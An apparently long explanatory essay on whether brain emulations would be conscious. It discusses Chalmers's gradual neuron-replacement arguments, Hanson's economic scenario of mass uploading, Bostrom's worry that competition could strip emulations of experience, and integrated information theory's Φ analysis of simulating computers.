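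Seth replies that your experience can change without your experiencing the change. He cites work on change blindness, in which people miss large changes to a scene in front of them. Those people are usually attending to something else, whereas you are staring at the apple, but attention may not help. To notice a change, you have to compare what you see with what you remember, and after the switch you remember the apple as red and judge that it is red now. You would find no difference, whatever had happened to the experience itself. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now considers fading qualia the stronger of his two arguments.

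Chalmers admits that the switch cannot rule out very slight shifts in shade. It also cannot rule out shifts that depend on speed, because a circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain cannot take over part of its work. He thinks it would be arbitrary for speed alone to change experience, but emulations might run at almost any speed.

He sees no point in performing the experiment, since we already know that the subject would report no change. The philosopher Susan Schneider's Chip Test, discussed in a later section, has the same problem.

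### People who are wrong about their own experience

Anton's syndrome makes the greengrocer's mistake seem more plausible. People with the syndrome are blind, usually because of damage to the visual cortex, but insist that they can see. They describe rooms they cannot see and walk into furniture. So a conscious person can be wrong about having any visual experience at all, which is a bigger mistake than the greengrocer's.

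Chalmers answers that these patients' reasoning is impaired, and that someone like that might believe anything, even that they are Napoleon. He claims only that rational people whose minds are working properly do not make such mistakes. But it is not obvious that the greengrocer's mind is working properly. Mogensen reports that the philosopher Ned Block thinks the processes she uses to judge her own experience are misfiring completely. Chalmers would deny this because her brain has the same organisation as a healthy one. Block objects that defining a healthy mind by its organisation begs the question, and he seems to be right.

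Anton's syndrome differs from the thought experiment because others can detect the patients' mistake, since the patients cannot do what sighted people do. Nobody has found a patient who lacks visual experience, claims to have it and passes every test of sight.

Neglect is a less clear case. It usually follows damage to the right side of the brain, and patients fail to respond to things on their left. They may leave the left half of a meal untouched and not feel that anything is missing. In some experiments, objects that patients say they cannot see still affect their answers, which suggests perception without experience. In *Consciousness and criterion*, the philosopher Ian Phillips raises a problem for every such study that relies on reports. A patient with a faint or doubtful experience has to decide whether it counts as seeing, and a cautious one will say no. If so, these patients experience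 more than they report, while the greengrocer experiences less. Neglect, like Anton's syndrome, is also easy for other people to detect.

Healthy people may have unreported experience too. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme holds that activity confined to the visual areas at the back of the brain can be conscious. Mogensen observes that people need not be able to report such activity. If Lamme is right, a healthy person can have an experience without judging that they have it. This, again, is the reverse of the greengrocer's case, in which the judgement would remain without the experience.

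As Chalmers says, the rule that rational people judge their experience correctly is empirical. All the evidence for it comes from people whose brains are made of neurons. If experience depends on neurons, we should expect the rule to hold for those people and fail once surgeons start replacing neurons with chips. Block makes a similar complaint, reported by Seth, that the replacement argument begs the question. Anyone who doubts that silicon can support experience already thinks the finished isomorph is wrong when it reports vivid red. The greengrocer's report comes from a process with exactly the same organisation, and it is hard to see why some remaining experience should make that process reliable.

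So the mistake is odd but not impossible, and Chalmers does not claim to prove otherwise. The oddness is still some reason to doubt substrate dependence, because believers in that view have to accept that our judgements about our own experience are right only because nobody has yet changed the material our brains are made of.

### Losing experience without fading

Mogensen offers a way to hold that experience requires a brain without accepting that the greengrocer is ever definitely conscious and wrong about her experience. Suppose that seeing the tomatoes is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, and that only brain activity will do, just as only H₂O is water. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it is still a pattern of brain activity. Similarly, if someone turns a bronze statue of Aristotle into gold one speck at a time,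 at some point there is no fact about whether it is still a bronze, but it is never a bronze of anyone else. Halfway through the surgery, there may be no fact about whether the greengrocer is experiencing vivid red, but she is definitely not experiencing grey. Nor can anyone truly say of a particular replacement that she had the experience before it and lacked it afterwards.

Some philosophers think that vague words always have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. On their view, one particular replacement would end vivid experience. Mogensen argues that this need not be mysterious, and compares it to writing a sentence about someone's bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time. The socks described in the faintest copy are as bright as those in the first. Then the pencil stops marking the paper, and there is no sentence to describe any socks. Vivid experience might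 end in the same way, with its content intact until nothing is left to carry it.

This reply depends on two controversial claims. The first is that there are borderline cases of consciousness, unless one accepts the sharp boundary. Chalmers thinks there are none, but Mogensen finds it incredible that a sharp line separates conscious from unconscious life, given how gradually humans evolved from single cells. The second is holism, the view that the parts of an experience are conscious only as parts of the whole. Without holism, replacing only the greengrocer's visual neurons would leave the greengrocer blind but unaware of it, with normal hearing and feeling, which is the kind of mistake Mogensen wants to avoid.

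Chalmers accepts a form of holism, so he is in a poor position to object. People who reject holism often do so because of theories like Lamme's, which also cast doubt on Chalmers's rule about judgement. Mogensen concedes that there may be a middle position. Someone could therefore deny that silicon has experience without believing in the greengrocer, though none of this is evidence for that denial. If that view is correct, gradual uploading might take people from vivid experience to none without any dimming in between.

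### Whether perfect parts are possible

The thought experiment requires chips that do exactly what neurons do. Seth, drawing on the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao, doubts that anyone could make them from silicon, because what neurons do depends so heavily on their chemistry. If the chips work differently, the person will behave differently too. Losing experience along the way would then be no more puzzling than falling asleep.

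Chalmers replies that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, there are no silicon isomorphs, and his principle applies only to isomorphs. The principle would then stand, but it would imply nothing about silicon. An emulation that met only Sandberg and Bostrom's softer standard, which tolerates small errors, would not strictly be an isomorph either. Part of the argument still applies, though. The greengrocer's case is strange because her judgements about colour stay the same while her experience changes. Imperfect chips could produce this if they were good enough to preserve her judgements, as any emulation that behaved like her would be.

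*Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post about Block's recent work, explains that he distinguishes the computational roles that processes play in the brain from the biological processes that play them. He argues that experience may need the biology. The surgeons keep every role but replace the biological processes that play it, so on Block's view the person could lose experience even if the chips worked perfectly.

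### From chips in the head to a program on a server

When the surgeons finish, the skull contains a silicon brain, with billions of chips acting physically on one another. Most plans for uploading end instead with a program running on an ordinary computer. Chalmers connects the two by suggesting that each neuron could be replaced with a process on an outside computer that communicates with the brain by radio, rather than with a chip.

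*Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (Shanahan, 2015) describes a version in which nanobots only relay signals between the remaining neurons and the software. A later section explains how this bears on integrated information theory. When two connected neurons have both been replaced by software, the connection between them moves into software too. Once the last neuron has been replaced, the whole brain is a program, and the person has behaved normally throughout. Anyone who thinks the program feels nothing has to say what the person experienced when half the brain was software, and may again have to accept that a case like the greengrocer's is possible.

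The argument therefore carries over to a server if the server preserves the brain's causal organisation. It is easier to doubt that a server does this than that chips do, because Chalmers's definition requires the system to divide into physical components whose states depend on one another as the neurons' states did. A chip that replaces a neuron is clearly such a component. But a simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and it affects other simulated neurons only when a processor reads those numbers, does arithmetic on them and stores the results.

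Seth cites the philosopher Derek Shiller, who warns that if anything can count as a part, even a bucket of water may briefly match the organisation of a brain. Shiller suggests, among other restrictions, that parts must play their roles through their own causal powers, and thinks this may be hard for non-biological systems to satisfy. Chalmers is much more permissive. He would extend the argument to one person doing the work of every neuron in turn and keeping written records of their states, provided the causal organisation survived. Someone can accept Chalmers's view that replacing neurons with chips would preserve consciousness but reject this extension and, with it, the idea that programs on ordinary servers could be conscious.

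The last step goes from a program that gradually replaced a living brain to the same program built from a scan of a dead one. If both run on the same kind of machine, they need not differ physically, so any difference in experience would have to come from their histories. Chalmers thinks it implausible that history could make such a difference without leaving a physical trace.

How the upload was made may matter more to whether it is the same person. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that it does not. They imagine replacing neurons faster and faster until all of them are replaced at once, and doubt that the person would survive at one speed but die at a very slightly higher one. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that a car survives the gradual replacement of its parts but not the replacement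 of all of them overnight, because in the gradual case its later state depends much more on its earlier state. Weber also notes that the scanned brains in Wiley and Koene's argument run on artificial neurons like those used in gradual replacement, so the comparison does not cover a simulation on an ordinary computer.

If Weber is right, people who want to survive uploading should choose the gradual method. But moving slowly into a program that feels nothing would not preserve their experience. *Asymmetrical replacement and the limits of functionalism* (2026) considers the reverse procedure, in which neurons gradually replace silicon, as part of a case against optimism about uploading. Someone who moved from a server back into living tissue this way would remember their years on the server as vivid, whether or not they had experienced anything there.

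## How most people could come to be emulations, from Hanson in 1994 to now

If uploading ended experience but only a few enthusiasts did it, nearly everyone would still have experiences. Under Premise 1, humans survive only as emulations, which requires a reason for almost everyone to upload. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) described a process that could start this shift without anyone planning it.

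Hanson assumed that engineers would learn to copy a brain before they learned to design anything equally intelligent from scratch. He compared copying a brain to moving a program to a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. Human labour would still be valuable when the first uploads appeared, and uploads could do the same work.

Hanson knew that some people would doubt that an upload feels anything. But he wrote that an upload "must act just as if it feels", so many others would believe that it does. The rest of his argument doesn't depend on who is right. A client who hires an upload to draft a contract gets the same contract whether or not it feels anything, and the upload affects other lawyers' wages in the same way.

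### Why wages fall

Hanson's main example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The copy needs no childhood or law school and can start work at once, but it must cover its own living costs, including its hardware, and may have to repay the loan that bought its brain and body. Suppose the copy can earn w a year, needs at least m a year to find life worth living, and owes d a year on the loan. The lawyer has reason to agree as long as

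w ≥ m + d

Each copy competes with the others for work, which pushes w down. Copying stops when w reaches m + d for the capable lawyer willing to live on the least. Even if most lawyers hated the idea of being copied, a few willing ones could make enough copies to fill the market. A large fraction of contract lawyers would then be copies of one person, and many of the original lawyers would be out of work.

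Other professions follow. If no upload knows a trade, an investor can pay to train one and then sell the labour of its copies, much as a software company pays once to write a program. Hanson expected janitors to be safe for longer than programmers, because their work needs a good body.

Ordinary populations cannot grow like this because children take so long to raise, but uploads could multiply as fast as factories could build their hardware. Hanson therefore expected natural selection to act on their values. Uploads who disliked copying themselves would become a smaller share of the population, and those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money. Selection would favor those whose habits earned their line of copies the best long-term financial return, and they would give up any "frills" that did not help them produce more. They would also worry less about death, and might see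 ending a short-lived copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party.

Nobody in this story sets out to replace biological humans. The lawyer wants company or income for her copies, the investor wants a return, and the client wants a cheap contract. A government could ban uploading, but Hanson thought that without a world government or strong treaties, some other country would eventually allow it. He also argued that delay would make the outcome more unequal. Computers would be cheaper by the time uploading began, so the first few dozen uploads could copy themselves faster and might fill almost every job before anyone else was uploaded.

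### The age of em

Hanson expanded the scenario into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he calls emulations "ems". In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed and most would be copies of the best few hundred humans. Most would also be "spurs", copies that do a few hours' work and then end or retire.

The blogger Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (2016) gives Hanson's estimates of growth. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years. Today's factories and machine shops need roughly one to three months to produce machinery equivalent to their own, and ems could supply the skilled labour to run as many factories as anyone could build. Hanson thinks that with further innovation the em economy might double every year, month, week or even day. Within a few years there would be trillions of ems.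 The era would last one or two calendar years, which a typical em would experience as one or two thousand. Then something would end it, perhaps a more advanced AI.

Alexander also describes how employers might use copying. A hospital could let an em surgeon have one good night's sleep, save a copy of the rested surgeon, and run a new copy from that save whenever the previous one got tired and was deleted. Another company might keep one em permanently on holiday and make a thousand copies of it every morning. The copies would work for twenty-four hours and then end, each remembering a life of almost constant leisure.

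Hanson does not claim much certainty for this picture. According to Alexander, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30 percent of future situations if his main assumptions hold, and for at least 10 percent overall.

### What happens to people who never upload

Two trillion ems would outnumber today's humans by more than two hundred to one, even if no human died. But premise 1 requires biological humans to disappear, and Hanson does not predict this during the age of em. He expects them all to retire. Ems would crowd into a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, "at least for a while".

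These retired humans would collectively be rich. If the economy doubled every month and their investments kept pace, their savings would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. People who owned nothing except their ability to work would miss out, so in 1994 Hanson advised his readers to diversify their assets and suggested taxing uploads and copies to compensate the losers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is less optimistic. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's notes on his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, quotes his warning that most humans might be poor, living only on savings or state subsidies. *Superintelligence 18* itself considers this unlikely if people own some capital, keep it and do not have too many children.

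It is harder to say whether they could hold on to it. In Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, an interview given ten years after the book, Hanson asks why workers today do not kill the retired and take their savings. He answers that anyone who joined in would have to wonder who was next. He thinks the same fear could protect humans if they and their artificial successors share laws, governments and financial markets. Successors who lived apart under their own institutions would have less reason for restraint.

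This argument is reasonable over a few decades, but ems would live much faster than humans. For a retired human to keep their savings for one calendar year, em institutions would have to respect human property for about a thousand years of em history. Few human institutions have lasted that long. Hanson wrote little about how these retired humans would live. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2016), estimated that about 2 percent of the book is about them.

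Competition can reduce a group's share of the population without reducing its numbers. Hanson wrote that people who did not want to be copied many times should expect "a rich but marginalized lineage". So his economics explains how most minds could come to be emulations, but premise 1 also needs the remaining humans to upload, die out or lose their means of support. Many might well choose to upload. Hanson pointed out that someone who uploaded and then avoided copying could be effectively immortal, which an old or ill person might find hard to refuse. If each generation had few children and uploaded at the end of life, biological humans could dwindle away without any conflict.

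Some groups would probably not follow. In the interview, Hanson says that the Amish and the Haredim (strictly observant Jews) have doubled every twenty years for a century while resisting the surrounding culture. At that rate, a population grows a thousandfold in two hundred years. Hanson thinks such groups might displace the present civilisation, whose birth rates are falling, within a few centuries. If he is right, the people who have the most children may be among those least likely to upload, which counts against premise 1.

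Hanson sees artificial minds as humanity's literal descendants, because in Darwinian theory a descendant is anything that arises from you and inherits some of your features. An emulation without experience would count as one. But he also says he wants the future to be full of beings roughly as content as most humans have been, and emulations that felt nothing would not be content.

### Two ways of losing experience

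If Hanson's ems have no experience, each person's experience ends when an emulation replaces their brain. This can happen only if some substrate-dependent theory is true. Bostrom worries instead that emulations could begin with experience and competition could later remove it, which could happen even if functionalism is true.

In *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?*, Bostrom assumes that copying the structure of a brain's computations on a computer in enough detail, such as neuron by neuron, would be sufficient for experience, and he says that this assumption is widely accepted. His worry is about what happens to the copy afterwards.

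One version is the "Mindless Outsourcers" scenario from his paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). In this scenario, as Liu (2019) explains in *Evolution "failure mode"*, competing uploads hand over more and more of their functions to external modules until they are effectively mindless. *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) describes the end point as a world in which people have handed all their thinking to programs that are not conscious.

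In Hanson's example, a lawyer might first buy a module that finds precedents faster than she can, and then one that drafts routine clauses. Each purchase lets her charge less, and rivals who insist on doing their own thinking lose clients. Later she buys modules that negotiate, plan her day and decide which work to accept. Eventually the modules do everything, and nobody needs to run the part that used to be her. Liu compares the process to modern chicken breeding, which selects for any profitable trait, such as a lack of feathers, which saves on air conditioning.

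Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons does not show that experience survives outsourcing, because it applies only to replacements that preserve the brain's causal organisation. The lawyer's modules do the same jobs with fewer resources, and will often have a different organisation as a result. Someone can therefore be certain that uploading preserves experience and still be unsure whether outsourcing does.

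Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence*, in a passage reprinted as *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (2014). He suggests that pleasure and pain might disappear in the long run, because an artificial mind could have a more efficient way of motivating itself. He also raises the more radical possibility that the workers would not be conscious at all. He finds this easiest to imagine with AI designed from scratch. But even an economy that began with conscious emulations could end up with unconscious workers, because owners and the emulations themselves would keep modifying the human design until little of it was left.

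Elsewhere in the book he imagines a society full of intricate, intelligent structures, none of them conscious, with economic miracles and nobody to benefit from them. He calls it "A Disneyland with no children" in a passage that Alexander quotes in *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014).

Losing experience through competition would probably be easier to notice than losing it through uploading, because the Mindless Outsourcers stop being faithful copies and their friends might see them change. They might also stop talking about their feelings, since that takes time and earns nothing. But the two processes cannot both remove experience, because if ordinary computers are the wrong substrate, emulations have none for competition to remove.

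### Whether competition would go that far

Alexander thinks the pressure would be very hard to resist. He argues that if minds compete for bare survival and can edit themselves and each other, they will lose everything that does not directly contribute to production, including love, family, art and hobbies. He reads Bostrom as adding consciousness to the list.

In his review of Hanson's book, Alexander describes how the editing might begin. Hanson suggests that ems may suppress their sexual desires to save time and attention. Alexander adds the equivalent of a stimulant drug, applied only to the brain regions where it helps, so that a worker's mind never wanders. He also imagines an employer controlling the reward centres of its workers' brains, so that they would never want to think about anything except their task. Alexander is not sure what it would mean to call such workers conscious,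 since they would do nothing interesting with their consciousness.

He places this world partway towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from his reading of the writer Nick Land. In that economy, a battery company replaces its workers with robots, then its inventor and chief executive with algorithms. Banks run by algorithms replace its shareholders. Its customers become other automated companies, which use the batteries in trucks that carry raw materials to more factories. Every replacement is profitable, and in the end the economy grows without serving anyone.

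But a worker who can think only about contracts still has experience, and it may be intense. Alexander gives good reasons to fear that competition would make lives narrow or bleak. To show that it would end experience, he would also need to show that something without experience can do the same work more cheaply. Bostrom says this is possible but does not argue that it is likely. If the flexible thinking that employers pay for always comes with experience, competition will preserve both. Bostrom also allows that the most productive state of mind for most jobs might be "joyful eagerness", in which case life in an emulation economy could be very good.

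Emulations might also have time to respond. Suppose one emulation in a million switches to a version without experience, and this version multiplies 1 percent faster than the others at each round of copying. It would need more than 900 rounds to make up one in a hundred emulations. If it multiplied twice as fast as the others, it would need only 14. Emulations have an enormous advantage over biological workers, so a society that wanted to stop uploading would have to act early. An emulation that was only slightly cheaper than others would spread more slowly, and the others could agree to tax or forbid it while it was still rare. A later section discusses Bostrom's proposals for taxes and global coordination.

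An agreement of this kind would work only if people could tell which change removes experience. That would be difficult because outsourcing may consist of thousands of small efficiency gains, none of which looks like the end of a mind. An upload that would refuse to give up everything might still accept each new module. So competition need not end experience, but preventing that would require a better understanding of experience than anyone has now.

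### If AI comes first

Hanson's economics assumes that emulations will be the cheapest workers who can do what humans do. In 1994 he based this assumption on his impression, after nine years of AI research, that designing intelligence was extremely hard, and he acknowledged that many colleagues disagreed. For the 2016 book he asked experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come toward human ability in the previous twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent of the way. At that rate the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years, whereas Hanson thought emulation might take about a century. AI Impacts recorded his view that AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several.

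Alexander objected that Hanson had set aside large surveys in which AI researchers gave much earlier dates, and had not asked neuroscientists about emulation at all. He also pointed out that inventors rarely succeed by copying biology in detail, since they built cars without artificial muscles and aeroplanes that did not flap their wings. In 2016, he noted, AI programs could beat chess grandmasters, while brain-emulation researchers were still struggling to make a simulated worm move.

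The gap is much wider now. As of late 2026, AI systems designed without copying anyone's brain can write large programs and have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. Schons estimates that a convincing human emulation is still decades away. AI has not yet made human workers unnecessary, so Hanson could still be right about which comes first, but the evidence is strongly against him.

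Hanson has partly changed his view. In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, he says emulations are "not obviously the first kind of AI we're going to get", though he still sees a substantial chance that they will be the first kind to reach human level. He defends the book by saying that a scenario with even a 1 percent chance deserves one in a hundred books about the future. He now fears the age of em will come later than he had hoped, because he expects falling birth rates and other cultural failures, rather than progress in AI, to delay it by shrinking the population and slowing innovation.

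If AI comes first, an emulated lawyer cannot charge more than the price of an AI that drafts equally good contracts. If that price is below m + d, investors have no reason to pay for her copies and the population explosion never starts. Hanson implied this in his 1994 paper when he wrote that people with loyal human-level AIs would have hardly any reason to work except for pleasure.

People might still upload to avoid dying, and AI could bring the technology sooner by speeding up research. But mass uploading would then depend on billions of individual decisions. It would probably be slower than Hanson's transition, and easier to stop if people came to doubt that emulations feel anything. It would also fit premise 1 more fully. Most of Hanson's ems are copies of a few hundred people, while everyone else grows old as usual. People who uploaded to stay alive would each give up their own brain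 and, if a substrate-dependent theory is true, their own experience.

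## Why integrated information theory says a digital emulation would feel almost nothing

Integrated information theory (IIT) is the most exact of the substrate-dependent theories. Giulio Tononi, who published its first version in 2004, doubts that emulations would feel much because of how the computers running them are wired, whereas Seth's doubt is that they would not be alive. IIT includes a procedure for determining whether a system has experience, how much, and of what kind, from a complete description of how its parts affect one another. Nobody can carry out this procedure on a brain or a server, but researchers have applied it to very small systems, including a tiny computer. Those results are the best guide to what IIT implies about emulations.

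### From experience to physical requirements

Tononi starts with experience itself and asks what is true of every possible experience, while most consciousness researchers look for brain activity that accompanies it. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022) gives the current version of his theory. It begins with the claim that experience exists, which nobody can coherently doubt, because doubting is an experience too. It then lists five properties of every experience, called axioms, and derives a physical requirement from each.

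| Axiom | In this experience | What a physical system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsicality | It exists for you, whoever else is watching | Parts that affect one another |
| Information | The wall is white and not some other colour | A present state that picks out a particular past and future state |
| Integration | You see one scene, not two separate halves | Causal power as a whole, beyond that of its parts |
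| Exclusion | It includes the wall in front of you but not the one behind | Definite borders |
| Composition | Your body is on the bed, and the bed is in the room | Groups of parts with their own causes and effects, which overlap |

The step from the second column to the third can be challenged. Albantakis and colleagues describe it as an inference to a good explanation, which is weaker than a proof. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, concede that nobody has shown that the axioms lead to these requirements and no others. The step assumes that to exist physically is to have causal power. If that is right, an experience that exists as a whole needs a physical system that has causal power as a whole. A functionalist can agree that you see a single scene and still hold that a program could represent that scene on hardware whose parts barely interact.

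In *The Problem with Phi*, Cerullo (2015) similarly accuses Tononi of confusing the unity of experience with the integration of information. Cerullo also questions how Tononi uses the information axiom. A light sensor in a dark room rules out only light. A person in the same room rules out every other scene they could have seen, and Tononi thinks this is why the person's experience is so much richer. Cerullo does not share that intuition. Brains do distinguish a huge number of possibilities, but that may just be because they represent the world, and it need not explain why anything feels like something.

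### How to calculate Φ

IIT's calculation starts with a causal model. Researchers put a system into each of its possible states and record in a table the probability of every state that could come next. Three on-off switches have eight possible states, so their table has eight rows and eight columns. The calculation uses only this table, so the switches' material and purpose make no difference.

The next step is to cut some of the connections, replacing the signals they carry with random noise, and measure how much causal power the system loses. Let p be the probability that the present state leads to the next state it most strongly selects, and let p_cut be the same probability after the cut. The loss is

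p × log₂(p / p_cut)

Suppose two switches, A and B, each copy the other's previous state. A is on and B is off, so A will certainly be off next and B will be on, and p is 1. If we cut the connection from A to B, B is equally likely to be on or off next. Then p_cut is 1/2, and the loss is 1 × log₂ 2, or 1. Now suppose B copies A but A responds only to outside signals. A cut from B to A then gives a loss of 0, because there is no connection in that direction.

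A system is only as integrated as its weakest point, so the calculation uses the cut that makes the least difference, after adjusting for the number of connections each cut breaks. The loss from that cut is the system's φ, or "small phi". The one-way pair has a φ of 0, which means it is two separate things. Researchers repeat the calculation for the causes of the present state and keep the lower of the two results.

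Many overlapping groups of parts can have a φ above 0, but exclusion allows only one of them to have experience. In one example from Albantakis and colleagues, the first of three units has a φ of 0.04 by itself, the first two together have 0.17, and all three have 0.13. The pair has the highest value, so it is a complex, and the third unit lies outside it.

Finally, researchers list every group of units within the complex that has its own irreducible cause and effect, and every overlap between those causes and effects. Each group and each overlap has a φ value, and these add up to Φ, or "big phi". Albantakis and colleagues identify the experience with this structure. Its shape determines what the experience is like, and Φ measures how much experience there is. Earlier versions of IIT also used Φ to find the complex.

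Φ depends far more on wiring than on the number of parts. Six units in a ring, each copying the one before, have a Φ of about 8, while six units with denser and more varied connections have a Φ of more than 11,000. This would explain why people who lose most of their cerebellum become clumsy and slur their speech but seem no less conscious, even though the cerebellum contains 69 billion of our 86 billion neurons. According to Tononi and Koch, the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently, whereas the cortex is densely interconnected.

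### Three machines that count coins

Albantakis and colleagues apply the procedure to three tiny machines, any of which could operate a tollbooth that opens its gate after eight coins. Each machine has three on-off units that cycle through their eight joint states in a fixed order, advancing one step for each coin and staying put when no coin arrives. Drivers could not tell the machines apart, and neither could an engineer who numbered each machine's states from 0 to 7 in order and watched only the numbers.

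However, the units affect one another differently in each machine. The first machine is a single complex with a Φ of 21.01. The second is also a single complex with the same φ, but fewer groups of its units have their own causes and effects, so its Φ is 3.64. In the third machine, one unit influences the other two, but neither influences it. This machine has a φ of 0 and splits into three complexes with very little Φ.

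Each of these machines emulates the other two by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, because their states match one to one and change in the same pattern. So if IIT is right, an emulation could meet that definition and still have much less experience than the original.

Chalmers could accept this result, because the machines do not match part by part, so they are not functional isomorphs. IIT conflicts with his view only if a copy can reproduce what every part does and still lack the original's experience.

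### Why the simulated brain does not count

Tononi and Koch consider a computer that simulates the biophysics of every neuron and synapse in the relevant parts of a brain. They argue that the simulated neurons have no causal power, just as a simulated giant star has no mass and so does not bend space-time around the computer. The computer itself does have causal power, so they apply IIT to it and ask which groups of its parts, presumably transistors, form complexes.

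Unlike Searle, who used the example of a simulated storm, Tononi and Koch have an account of what experience is. If they are right that experience is a kind of physical causal power, a simulated brain has no more experience than a simulated star has mass. The comparison explains their view well, but someone who rejects their account has no reason to accept the comparison.

In 2015 they had not calculated Φ for any computer, but they wrote that they "suspect" a computer would break down into many tiny complexes. Each transistor takes signals from only a few others and passes them on to only a few, whereas a neuron in the cortex has thousands of connections. They also expected a computer's causal power to be greatest over the very short ticks of its clock, while human experience seems to change over about a tenth of a second.

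These tiny complexes would still have some experience. Tononi and Koch think that even a light sensor with one memory element has a trace of it, just as matter one degree above absolute zero has a trace of heat. A server running an emulation would contain an enormous number of these traces, but exclusion prevents them from adding up to a larger experience. None of them would resemble the life that the emulation described, so they would be little better than nothing for someone hoping to go on living.

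### Four gates and the computer that simulates them

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, including Tononi and Koch, tested this suspicion on a very small computer in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024, revised March 2025). They compared pairs of systems made of simple on-off units. In each pair, one system was a basic stored-program computer, which keeps both its instructions and its data in memory, programmed to simulate the other exactly.

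*Only what exists can cause* (2022), an essay on free will by Tononi's group, describes a system of four logic gates and a computer of 117 gates that simulates it. The four gates form a single complex. The computer does everything they do, but as a whole it has a φ of 0. Parts of it, such as the clock and the memory registers, form small complexes of their own.

These small complexes stay the same whatever the computer simulates. If the same is true of a server, its traces of experience would be identical whether it was emulating a woman at her wedding, emulating her at her mother's funeral, or forecasting rain. So the emulation would not have even a faint version of the woman's experience.

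It is less clear whether the result applies to whole brains. According to *Only what exists can cause*, the result does not depend on the size of either system, though the essay sets aside quantum computers and fully neuromorphic ones. Findlay and colleagues conclude more cautiously that a computer could simulate our behaviour without our experience, "possibly even by simulating the neurons in our brain".

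To show that a whole machine has a φ of 0, researchers need to find only one cut that makes no difference, and a larger machine of the same design would probably have one too. Showing that no large part of the machine forms a complex is much harder, because there are many parts to check. In *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, Albantakis (2025) explains that the numbers of states, subsystems and possible cuts all grow exponentially with the size of a system. Researchers therefore usually work with systems of three to six units.

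Real emulations would also run on different hardware, such as the linked graphics processors of the Fudan simulation, which are wired very differently from a 117-gate computer. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (2025), which proposes methods for assessing real machines, leaves open whether such hardware could be conscious. Under IIT, the functions a computer performs do not make it conscious, but its physical causal power might.

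### Could a computer form a large complex?

Chalmers reasonably asks why an ordinary computer should not form a large complex, since it has plenty of feedback. The processor changes the contents of memory, which affect what the processor does next. Findlay and colleagues show that this need not be enough, since their computer has a φ of 0 despite this feedback.

For larger computers, the answer may depend on what counts as a unit. IIT allows researchers to group small parts into larger units if that gives a higher φ, which is why the units in a brain might be neurons and not molecules. If the transistors in a server could be grouped so that each group behaved like one neuron, the server might form a large complex. But ordinary computers use the same circuits to update many simulated neurons in turn, so no group of transistors in the processor belongs to any one simulated neuron.

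Some functionalists also care about a system's internal causes. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes that, to be conscious, an artificial system must physically reproduce the causal organisation that matters for consciousness, and that describing this organisation or matching its outputs is not enough. On this view, whether a stored-program computer qualifies depends on how both its hardware and software are organised. So someone can agree with Tononi that internal causes matter without accepting his conclusion about emulations.

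### Twin Tononi

IIT measures consciousness by Φ, which need not fall in the usual version of neuron replacement if the chips physically act on one another as the neurons did. In Shanahan's version, from *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, software replaces the neurons, and the physical feedback between them disappears. If IIT is right, nearly all of the person's experience disappears too.

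Shanahan makes Tononi the patient and supposes that nobody tells him about the procedure. This "Twin Tononi" keeps defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. Then someone shows him a scan of his head in which every biological neuron is inactive. He has to reject the scan, admit that he is not conscious, or accept that a simulated brain can be conscious. Shanahan expects him to choose the last, because Tononi and Koch call their own consciousness the one fact they are absolutely certain of, and the twin would be just as certain.

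The real Tononi would have to say his twin is wrong, but Shanahan asks what makes Tononi's own certainty any better. Tononi did not scan his brain and calculate Φ before deciding he was conscious. He says he is conscious because of a chain of causes that his twin's software matches step for step, and Shanahan argues that Φ plays no part in either chain.

Tononi's group would dispute that last claim. In *Only what exists can cause*, they argue that only a complex exists in its own right, and that only what exists in this way can truly cause anything. On this view, Tononi's report comes from his experience, while his twin's comes from a collection of transistors with no significant experience. But the group accepts that a precise simulation of Tononi's neurons could predict almost everything he does, so he would say the same thing whether or not there was an experience behind it. Tononi may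 know that he is conscious simply by being conscious, but his saying so cannot show anyone else that he is not the twin.

Shanahan also imagines torturing Twin Tononi, who screams and begs for mercy, and then switching his biological neurons back on. Tononi would remember terrible pain. To be consistent with IIT, he could say that the pain never happened but the memory is horrible. So Shanahan offers him $10,000 to go through it again, this time erasing the memory before switching him back. If IIT is right, this is free money, but Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept.

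He is probably right, but refusing would make sense for anyone with even a small doubt about IIT. By agreeing, someone 95 percent confident in the theory would still accept a one-in-twenty chance of torture. Similarly, functionalists might be fairly sure that an upload would have experience and still not want to bet their lives on it by undergoing destructive uploading.

Cerullo uses the fading and dancing qualia arguments against IIT in much the same way. But IIT's supporters can accept some of the consequences that Chalmers finds implausible, such as sudden changes in experience. Tononi and Koch expect that if surgeons gradually weakened the connections between the two halves of the brain, one experience would abruptly become two when the φ of the whole brain fell below that of each half.

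Albantakis and colleagues also predict that if part of the brain's main complex stopped working completely, the person would be unaware that anything was missing. Their theory makes it less surprising that the greengrocer would fail to notice her loss of colour.

### Whether reports can test IIT

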